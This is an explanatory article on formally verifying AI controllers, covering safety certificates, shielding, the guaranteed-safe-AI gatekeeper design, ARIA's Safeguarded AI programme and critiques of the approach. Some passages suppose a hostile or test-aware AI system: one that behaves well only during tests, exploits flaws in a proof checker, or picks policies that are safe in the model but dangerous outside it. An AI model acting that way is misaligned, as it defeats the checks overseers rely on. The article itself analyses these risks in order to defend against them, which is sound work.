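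Now suppose the wind can be stronger, with |w| ≤ 0.5. The bound becomes 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the proof fails, even though the network and the verified facts about it are unchanged. The vehicle may still stay in its lane. If the network's error is zero near the edge, the vehicle stays within 1 metre. If the error is 0.2 at x = 1 and a gust of 0.5 pushes the same way, the vehicle leaves the lane and enters a region where the verifier has proved nothing about the network. The smallest interval for which the argument works is now |x| ≤ 1.2, so the proof would need a wider lane and a network verified over that width.

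The example first fixes the condition that the network must satisfy, then uses a single-output verifier to check it. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE that does this for realistic systems. VerSAILLE starts from a control envelope (a description of which actions are safe in which states) that engineers have proved safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. From this it derives a specification, and any network that meets it has the same safety guarantee for unlimited time. Its developers demonstrated the method on airborne collision avoidance.

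### Disturbances without a hard limit

The worked example requires a firm limit on w. Often no such limit exists, because a gust of any strength is possible, though stronger gusts are rarer. In that case, a certificate can bound the probability of harm.

Take a function V that assigns a number to each state and satisfies four conditions for some probability p below 1:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
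- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- From any state where V is below 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

The probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most 1 − p. For p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 on the unsafe states, and the probability of reaching them is at most 1%.

To see why, suppose we stop the system as soon as V reaches 1/(1 − p), which must happen no later than its first unsafe state. Let q be the probability that it has stopped within n steps. The expected value of V starts at no more than 1 and never rises, so it is still at most 1 after n steps. The stopped runs contribute at least q/(1 − p) to this expected value, and the other runs contribute at least 0. So q/(1 − p) ≤ 1, and therefore q ≤ 1 − p. The bound does not depend on n, so it holds however long the system runs. Mathematicians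 call a process whose expected value never rises a supermartingale.

Suppose a robot starts ten metres from a ledge. At each step it moves one metre towards the ledge with probability 1/3 and one metre away with probability 2/3. Let V be 2ᵏ, where k is how many metres closer to the ledge the robot is than when it started. The expected next value is (1/3)·2V + (2/3)·V/2 = V, so V does not rise in expectation. V is 1 at the start and 1,024 at the ledge, so the probability that the robot ever falls is at most 1 in 1,024.

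If a wall keeps the robot from retreating more than five metres, the argument fails. At the wall, the robot stays in place with probability 2/3, so the expected next value is 4V/3. The certificate should fail here, because a robot trapped between a wall and a ledge will eventually take fifteen steps in a row towards the ledge.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) strengthened the fourth condition so that the certificate also proves the system reaches the target set. Outside that set, the expected value of V must fall by at least a fixed amount ε at each step. V starts at no more than 1 and cannot drop below 0, so the decrease can continue for at most 1/ε steps on average. With probability at least p, the system reaches the target without entering the unsafe set. The method cannot prove p = 1 when there are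 unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

Guarantees of this kind weaken over long tasks. If a robot must pass through five rooms and each passage succeeds with probability at least 0.9, the guarantee for the whole route is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) combines separately certified policies in this way for a simulated nine-room building. It also proves that the same certificates imply a tighter bound than multiplying the probabilities gives, which matters most when a task has many stages.

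### Learning the certificate

Finding a suitable function is the hard part, and there is no general method to construct one for nonlinear systems. Researchers now often train a neural network to serve as the certificate, since neural networks can represent many functions.

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, constructed Lyapunov functions with a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at a finite sample of states. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. If it finds one, it adds that state to the sample and training resumes. If it proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate. The guarantee depends only on the final check, not on how the learner arrived at the function.

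Abate and colleagues' example is a system in which x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y, within a circle of radius 100 around the origin. An obvious candidate is V = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. Its rate of change is 2x²(y − 1) − 2y², which is 192 at x = 10, y = 2. V rises there, so this state is a counterexample. A better candidate is V = x² + 2500y², whose rate of change is 2x²(y − 1) − 5000y². This is negative everywhere in the circle except at the origin, because (y − 1)/y² is at most 1/4 and x² is at most 10,000. Their network had two neurons that square their inputs, which is enough to represent this function. Their loop found a valid certificate in three rounds, after two counterexamples.

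Larger regions are harder. In timing tests, a network with two neurons took 0.06 seconds for radius 10 and 3.68 seconds for radius 100, but timed out at radius 500. A network with 50 neurons took 12 seconds at radius 500. Networks with two hidden layers never succeeded beyond radius 100. Abate and colleagues cannot guarantee that the loop ends.

A Lyapunov function that is valid on a region also doesn't guarantee convergence from every point in that region. From x = 1, y = 10, well inside the circle, x first climbs to about 810, far outside the region the verifier checked. The function V = x² + 2500y² guarantees convergence only from starting points whose trajectories it keeps inside the circle, such as those where V is at most 10,000. These points form a flat ellipse in which y never exceeds 2.

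Žikelić and colleagues' 2022 method trains the policy and the certificate together. Their verifier places a grid over the state space and checks a slightly stricter condition at the grid points. The functions have a known limit on how fast they can change, so the extra margin covers the states in between. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a limit of three hours. The highest success probabilities the method could verify were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum upright and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. These are lower bounds, so the policies may do better in practice, but a certificate that allows failure in nearly one run in ten would be far too weak for a passenger aircraft.

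In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately trained the initial policies for less time. With the policy held fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the policy, it found certificates for two, with 96.7% and 80.9%, but failed on the pendulum. It seems easier to find a policy and its certificate together than to find a certificate for a policy trained without one.

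The grid grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. With 100 points along each axis, two dimensions require 10,000 points and six require a trillion. Recent work tries to reduce the computation in other ways. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds verification into the training objective, so that a network is a valid barrier function once training converges. Its test networks had at most ten neurons per layer, and the size they needed depended more on the complexity of the dynamics than on the number of dimensions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns controllers and probabilistic certificates together for systems that change continuously under random noise.

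Repeated structure in a system can also make safety easier to prove. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) studies platoons of vehicles that follow one another. Training and verifying a new controller for the whole platoon did not finish for 30 or 300 vehicles. However, a controller and certificate from a platoon of three could be reused for the larger ones with no extra computation, because each vehicle interacts with the others in the same pattern. This works only for systems with such a regular structure.

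### Shielding

When a proof covers only some of the states, a developer can add a shield, which is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces any it cannot verify as safe. The developer then needs a proof for the shield instead of the policy, and the shield must always have a safe action available. Corsi and colleagues note that checking every action may be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly, and that the replacement may be a poor choice for the task.

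Verification-guided shielding reduces both drawbacks. Before deployment, a verifier identifies a region of inputs where the policy's actions are certified to meet the specification, and the shield then acts only outside that region. In June 2026, Corsi and colleagues applied this method to the small network that selects their robots' actions. They tested it in simulation on a two-dimensional playground, a wheeled robot indoors and a four-legged robot outdoors. For the indoor robot, they tried two versions of the large model that guides this network, a custom one and SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

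| Task | Safety sensor values | Certified share of inputs | Verification time | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 11 | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 3 | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

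With the shield, no violations occurred on any task. The shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions, but with SmolVLA this lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points.

Corsi and colleagues also ran an indoor policy on a physical robot for 18 episodes. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes both with and without the shield, but it collided in 27.8% of episodes without the shield and never collided with it on. The shield clearly helped, although 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

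The certificate behind these results is weaker than the invariants above in two respects. It relies partly on sampling, and here it allows up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, at 99.99% confidence. That 0.5% is a share of the region's volume, not of the robot's time, so a policy that spends all its time in one-twentieth of the input space could, in the worst case, act unsafely in up to about 10% of its steps without contradicting the certificate. This weaker guarantee is accepted because it is faster to compute. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. ε-ProVe, the tool that Corsi and colleagues extended, mapped about 90% of them in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

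The verified property also concerns single actions, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close. It prevents collisions over time only if the zone where it applies is wider than the distance the robot can travel between decisions. The simulated indoor robot moves at most about 6 centimetres per decision, so a modest zone is enough, but the car at the start of this section would need a larger one. The argument also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle. The indoor robot measures distance along 11 rays across a half circle. If these are evenly spaced, an object 30 centimetres wide can stand undetected between two of them one metre away.

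### Where the methods stop

According to Manganaris and colleagues, reachable-set tools have succeeded mostly in small simulated settings, such as quadrotors, simplified cars and objects whose acceleration the policy controls directly. A related method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game and computes the states from which the policy can stay safe whatever the opponent does. In its traditional form it also relies on a grid, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Certificate functions scale better but cover a narrower range of properties, mainly staying in a set and converging to a goal. Marzari and colleagues add that there are no standard benchmarks for safety over many steps, which makes it hard to compare methods or measure progress.

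A closed-loop proof is much harder for a policy that acts on camera images, because it needs a model of how every image changes as the robot moves, and an image has thousands of pixels. Corsi and colleagues avoid this problem by using simple sensors, but acknowledge that their approach leaves out requirements such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table.

Manganaris and colleagues say an advantage of certificate methods is that they do not need an explicit model of the dynamics, while *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) observes that most neural barrier methods assume full knowledge of the system. Both can be right, because a learner can train a candidate certificate on recorded runs alone, but proving that the candidate works in every state requires knowing f, or at least limits on it. Developers can allow for an imperfect model by treating its errors as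 part of the disturbance w, but as in the worked example, the proof then fails once w is large enough.

The policy's architecture also limits what can be verified. Most tools handle fairly small networks that map the current input directly to an action. A policy with memory may act differently on the same input depending on what came before, so a verifier has to account for every internal state the policy could be in. Marzari and colleagues note that current methods tend to include internal states that no real history would produce. This can cause false alarms or bounds too loose to be useful. Transformers raise the same difficulty because they take in histories of varying length.

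When developers cannot prove that a policy is safe, they can still test the closed loop statistically. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, start with a small region of starting states that a Lyapunov function certifies under a simplified model. They then train the policy on a larger region, test it in simulated runs with random starting states and disturbances, and add any failures to the training set. After a long enough series of tests without a failure, they enlarge the region again. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as mathematically certified ones for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If the quadrotor has the usual twelve state variables, compared with four for the cart and pole, both regions are only about 1.57 times as wide in each direction.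 But the statistical guarantee permits a small fraction of runs to fail and covers only a fixed number of steps.

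## How guaranteed safe AI uses proof

Most proofs that a policy stays safe over time cover small policies in simple models of their surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the approach to AI systems in general, including ones more intelligent than people. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, and Alessandro Abate, who works on learned certificates.

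Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. A system that can recognise a test, for example, might behave well only while the test lasts. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of powerful AI systems to show, with similar rigour, that the risk of serious harm is below a limit society has chosen.

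### World model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

The world model is necessary because many requirements concern consequences. For example, whether "Nobody comes to harm by following the chatbot's advice" is true depends on what people do with the advice and how their bodies react. A verifier needs no facts about the world to check "The chatbot never names a poison on this list", because that claim is only about the chatbot's outputs.

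In the formal version of the definition, the specification assigns a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy π and world model m. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For example, let φ(π, m) be the probability that the robot near the ledge never falls. The robot's certificate proves that φ(π, m) is at least 1,023/1,024, or about 0.99902. The robot qualifies if the minimum is 0.999, but not if it is 0.9999.

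A world model may also return a set of probability distributions rather than just one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for modelling people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict. A model for a driving policy could list everything a pedestrian might do without saying how likely each action is, and the verifier would have to show that the policy is safe in every case. The larger the set, the more cautiously the car has to drive for the proof to succeed.

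Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. Each of the three components has its own scale, so Level 4 on one scale does not correspond to Level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
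| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by the system's responses |
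| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, also guided by internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, directed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
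| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The lane-keeping proof combines a hand-written model with a Level 3 specification and a Level 9 verifier. The statistical certificates for language models are closest to Level 3 on the verifier scale, because the certifier draws prompts at random from a template.

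Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an economy or an ecosystem. For those, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, and experts would then audit the program. Another option is to train a neural network to estimate which of many possible theories best fit the data. A single system can also combine levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

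### What counts as a quantitative guarantee

The strongest guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues consider is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker, but still holds when someone relies on it. They also accept an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation, although it may be far off at any given time and there may be no way to tell how far. Their definition is therefore broader than their recommendation, since they also write that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or higher.

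All of these guarantees hold within the world model, so even a perfect proof gives little assurance over long periods unless the model is extremely reliable. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, or under two minutes for a controller that acts ten times a second. To keep the bound at 99.9% over the same period, ε must be about 1 in a million.

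### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme on this approach at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder. The programme used "gatekeeper" to mean an arrangement in which an AI system may act only if its output passes verification.

People first write the world model and the specification, with help from an AI system that might draft the model, criticise a proposed specification, or look for situations in which two candidate specifications conflict. For the vehicle, the results are the equation x' = x + 0.5·π(x) + w, the limit |w| ≤ 0.1 on the wind, and the requirement |x| ≤ 1. Experts have to examine all three, because no later step will reveal that the wind can be stronger than the assumed limit.

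A different AI system then produces a policy and a certificate. The system can use any method, and nobody has to understand how the policy works. For the vehicle, it submits a neural network, a proof that the network's output is always within 0.2 of −x, and the claim that the set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant.

A small program checks the submission and accepts or rejects it. Checking the claim about the invariant set takes one line of arithmetic. The claim about the network is much harder to check, because most network verifiers do not yet produce a checkable proof. Until they do, the gatekeeper depends on the verifier being correct, and the verifier is a far larger program than the checker.

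If the checker accepts the policy, the operator deploys it together with a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. Suppose the vehicle is at x = 0.4 and the policy outputs −0.4. The model allows a next position between 0.1 and 0.3. If the vehicle instead ends up at 0.45, w must have been 0.25, which is above the limit. The vehicle is still well inside its lane, but the proof no longer applies, so the backup controller takes over and brings it to a stop. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe. In their driving example, the backup has a more limited specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the environment.

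This monitor checks the assumptions behind the proof, whereas a shield checks the policy's actions. It can detect a broken assumption only after the break has occurred, so the system needs some margin. After its first step, the vehicle is always within 0.7 metres of the centre. From there, a gust of w = 0.55 can push it to at most 0.35 + 0.1 + 0.55 = 1 metre, so it is still in its lane when the backup takes over. A stronger gust could push it out before the monitor reacts. The monitor also cannot detect a change in anything the sensors do not measure.

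Operators can limit their exposure to model errors by approving a policy only for a fixed period. At the end of the period, the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. The time limit also makes the proof easier, because it has to cover fewer steps.

### Why an untrusted system may search for the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check formal proofs, while finding the proofs may require the most capable AI available. People can examine code that short closely, which they can't do with a large neural network.

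The validity of a proof also does not depend on who found it or why. A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, including those submitted by a system trying to deceive it. If the checker is unsound, a capable system searching for proofs that the checker will accept may find the errors that let invalid ones through. The gatekeeper therefore needs a trustworthy checker, but the system that searches for proofs can be unreliable or even hostile.

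A hostile system still has some freedom, because many policies satisfy any given specification. It could submit a policy that stays in the lane but sways enough to make the passengers ill. The proof would still be valid, because the specification doesn't mention comfort. If the system helped write the specification, it could also do harm at that stage. In *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out the current plans for ARIA's programme, Ammann (2026) expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving. Several of the programme's projects therefore aim to help people write and audit them.

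### Proofs about code and hardware

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes replacing a neural network with ordinary software and proving safety properties of the software instead. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that an AI system could write the software directly. Alternatively, researchers could use automated interpretability tools to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned, then rewrite that algorithm as code that a verifier can handle. This second approach works only if the network has learned an algorithm simple enough to extract.

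Computer scientists have used the term "proof-carrying code" since the 1990s for programs that come with a proof of their own safety. The recipient publishes a rule, such as "the program reads and writes only its own memory". The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient does not need to trust the supplier or the network that delivered the program. If someone changes the program on the way, the checker rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the changed program, in which case that program also obeys the rule.

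Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates a program from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. The world model is small, consisting of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. This makes the task far easier to formalise than "avoid harm". However, a proof that the two programs behave alike would not reveal a mistake in the original's logic, which the translation would reproduce.

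Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, a program can flip bits in one row by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs to extend down to the physical level. They propose a collection of simple components, including sensors, memory devices and processors. Each would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would build larger systems from these components, and the proof for each system would rely on the proofs for its parts.

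They suggest several early applications:

- computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials
- AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, or that have a remote off switch
- sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys
- machines for making DNA that cannot produce certain pathogens.

The DNA machine shows how much the difficulty depends on the specification. Engineers can already write down a rule against producing any sequence on a given list, because that rule refers only to symbols. A rule against producing any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and nobody has a complete one.

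In an online comment, Omohundro argues that formal models are the only practical way to assure the security of software, cryptography, hardware and social mechanisms. He proposes that engineers design systems in tools such as Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and prove that a specified class of attackers cannot violate specified safety criteria. Such a proof covers only attackers in that class, and real attackers may fall outside it. For example, a proof that no program can extract a key does not rule out extracting it by measuring the chip's power use.

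The American research organisation RAND has studied how such methods could protect the infrastructure on which AI runs. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for facilities that run trained models and protect them from attacks by the most capable states. The design divides a facility into separate parts, uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols for communication between the parts. This would make a model harder to steal or alter, but the proofs would not cover what the model does. Another RAND study, published in June 2026, examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page about the study.

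### Models that prove their own answers

Instead of proving anything about a model as a whole, a user can ask for a proof of each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train what they call self-proving models. The model gives an answer y to a question x, a verifier may then ask it further questions, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects y. People write the verifier by hand for one kind of task and prove two things about it:

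- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer.
- Soundness: no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a wrong answer with probability greater than s.

The number s is the soundness error, and it may be greater than zero because some verifiers use random checks. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two large matrices A and B. Computing AB again would be slow, so the verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work. If C is wrong, the test detects the error with probability at least 1/2, so after 20 independent tests s is below one in a million. However, if the model can try again after each rejection, the chance that a wrong answer is eventually accepted grows. With s equal to one in a million, that chance could reach about 63% after a million attempts, so the user has to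 limit the number of attempts or make s much smaller.

Soundness applies to every question and every model, but Amit and colleagues measure how often a particular model proves its answers as an average over a chosen distribution of questions. If the verifier has soundness error s and accepts a fraction β of the model's answers, at least a fraction β − s of all the model's answers are correct.

They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 1071 and 462, the answer is 21, and the proof is the pair of numbers −3 and 7, because −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21. A verifier only needs to check that this equation holds and that 21 divides both 1071 and 462. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, which means the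 soundness error is zero. For example, the model could not prove the answer 7, which also divides both numbers, because every sum of multiples of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 21.

Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
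| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own proofs and training reinforced those that the verifier accepted. This took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate a GCD. Models that saw only the first few steps during training could also prove answers for pairs that needed more, so they had learned more than how to copy the algorithm.

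With training on proofs alone, 38.5% of all answers were correct but lacked a valid proof. A user who relied on the verifier would have had to discard them but would never have accepted a wrong one, which is how one wants an untrusted system to fail. However, the experiment is only a demonstration, because an ordinary computer can find the GCD of two such numbers almost instantly. The method is worth using only where an answer is much easier to check than to find. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each kind of task.

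Many questions people ask AI have no formal definition of a correct answer, so nobody can write a sound verifier for them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the case where a person checks the answers. The person may make mistakes, so the guarantee has to allow for a persuasive model convincing them to accept wrong answers.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's programme was the most direct attempt to put the gatekeeper into practice. Ammann, its current director, explains that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to use this success to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. The programme's three parts were tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could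 use the tools, and applications.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained why the programme had cancelled its machine-learning part. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he believed that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills the programme had meant to develop. Applications for the second phase of this part were about to close, but he thought he would probably not select any team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

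Ammann's plan of May 2026 also drops the original political aim. She judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI. It puts cybersecurity first, because the need is urgent and earlier projects have shown that verification works there. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

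The two changes mean that the programme's most ambitious claim, that a gatekeeper can control a powerful AI system in a complex environment, remains untested. Neither change resulted from a failed experiment with a gatekeeper. The planned applications still include controllers with a monitor and a certified backup, in fields such as energy, transport and medical devices, but these come after software. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 ARIA had not yet allocated some of the money for applications.

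### AI-written proofs of software

The revised programme depends on AI greatly reducing the effort needed to write software proofs. The best evidence that such proofs are worth having comes from proofs that people wrote. In HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components including the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the effort required, which has grown steeply with the size of the system.

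There is less evidence that AI can remove this obstacle. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently rewrote a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. This shows that AI can write large programs, but not that it can prove them correct. If anything, it makes the problem more pressing, since people now have more code to check. Ammann also lists recent systems that formally prove olympiad-level mathematics. Those problems are already stated precisely, whereas for most software someone first has to work out what the program should do.

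Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train one model to translate ordinary mathematical text into formal statements and another to try to prove them. When a proof passes the checker, it becomes training data for the prover. If the proved statement is also useful in the same places as the original text, the translator learns from it as a correct translation. But the proof checker guarantees only that the statement follows from the axioms, so the translator could still learn to produce statements slightly weaker than the original and easier to prove.

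They argue that such a system could be fairly safe even if it became an expert prover, because it would interact only with a theorem prover and learn little about the world outside mathematics and computer science. ARIA has since chosen to use general-purpose commercial models instead, which do not have this restriction. It plans to release its tools openly so that AI companies can use them in training. Dalrymple thinks a proof checker gives a training signal that is much harder for a model to game than a set of tests. According to Ammann, it is still an open question how much AI models can help the programme while their alignment and reliability remain uncertain.

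## The premises of a safety proof

A gatekeeper can establish that a policy meets a specification in a world model. Whether people are safe depends on two premises that no proof checker can confirm: that the world model covers what will happen, and that the specification captures what matters. Most criticism of guaranteed safe AI concerns one of these two premises.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

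Suppose a proof shows that the probability of an accident within the model is at most p, and that the model has a probability m of being wrong where it matters. The proof gives no information about the second case, so we have to allow for a certain accident there. This gives

P(accident) ≤ (1 − m)·p + m.

If p is one in a million and m is 1%, the bound is 0.00000099 + 0.01, or about 1%, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the model. Improving the proof until p is one in a billion lowers the bound only from 1.0001% to 1.0000%, whereas halving m nearly halves it. Doubt about the specification adds to the bound in the same way, so a 2% chance that the specification omits a kind of harm the policy could cause would raise the total to about 3%.

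This is a worst case. If the probability of an accident when the model is wrong is only one in a thousand, the total risk from the model and the proof is about 11 in a million. That lower figure is reasonable for a policy nobody designed to exploit the model's errors. If a hostile AI system could search for policies that are safe in the model and dangerous outside it, planning should assume the worst case. Machines that rely on the same model would also fail together. For a thousand such machines, a 1% chance of error could mean a 1% chance that all of them lose their protection at once.

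The proof does not supply m either. If we take m as the share of situations in which the model's predictions fail, then by the earlier testing rule, about 300 independent comparisons without a failure support a figure of 1%. Matching the proof's one in a million would take about three million comparisons, which is the testing the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

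Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are unrealistic in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers his arguments point by point.

Dickson begins by observing that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

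Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model only has to be accurate, not exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49, and that is enough to prove that a system won't overheat if overheating starts at 60. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, which means it allows everything that can happen and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues add that current physics appears completely accurate within certain domains, so a model could in principle be a proved simplification of physical law. They acknowledge that this would take immense computation. Knowing the laws that govern every atom in a cell does not give us a usable rule for predicting what the cell will do.

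Dickson's next premise is that nobody can measure the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann responds that only exact predictions require complete measurements, and that a model can start from a range of values instead. This works if the range stays narrow, but in a chaotic system it grows quickly. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds. The model is still sound, but its predictions are then too broad to rule anything out. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for scientifically well-understood domains that chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

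Human behaviour causes a similar problem. Dickson asks how anyone could model whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation, since the reader might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. If the model allows for every possible reaction, hardly any useful answer would pass, because misuse is one of those reactions. Ammann considers a formal specification of safety for chatbots intractable and sees better prospects in electrical grids and supply chains.

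Dickson's last premise is that no breakthrough will change this soon. He expects AI to help find proofs, but not to help with the modelling and specification that must come first. Experts have spent millions of hours on these sciences, and he doubts that adding AI systems of expert human ability would be enough. If superintelligence is needed, he argues, the help will arrive too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and point out gaps while people audit the results, much as coding assistants already help programmers. Progress in theorem proving does not settle this disagreement, because Dickson already accepts that AI will help find proofs.

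Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

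Part of the dispute is about what the proposals claim. Dickson writes that their advocates hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied online that the approach does not depend on this, because a specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. This is true of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition includes probabilistic bounds. But Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call their version "the only hope for a guaranteed solution to the control problem", so some advocates do make the stronger claim.

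### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

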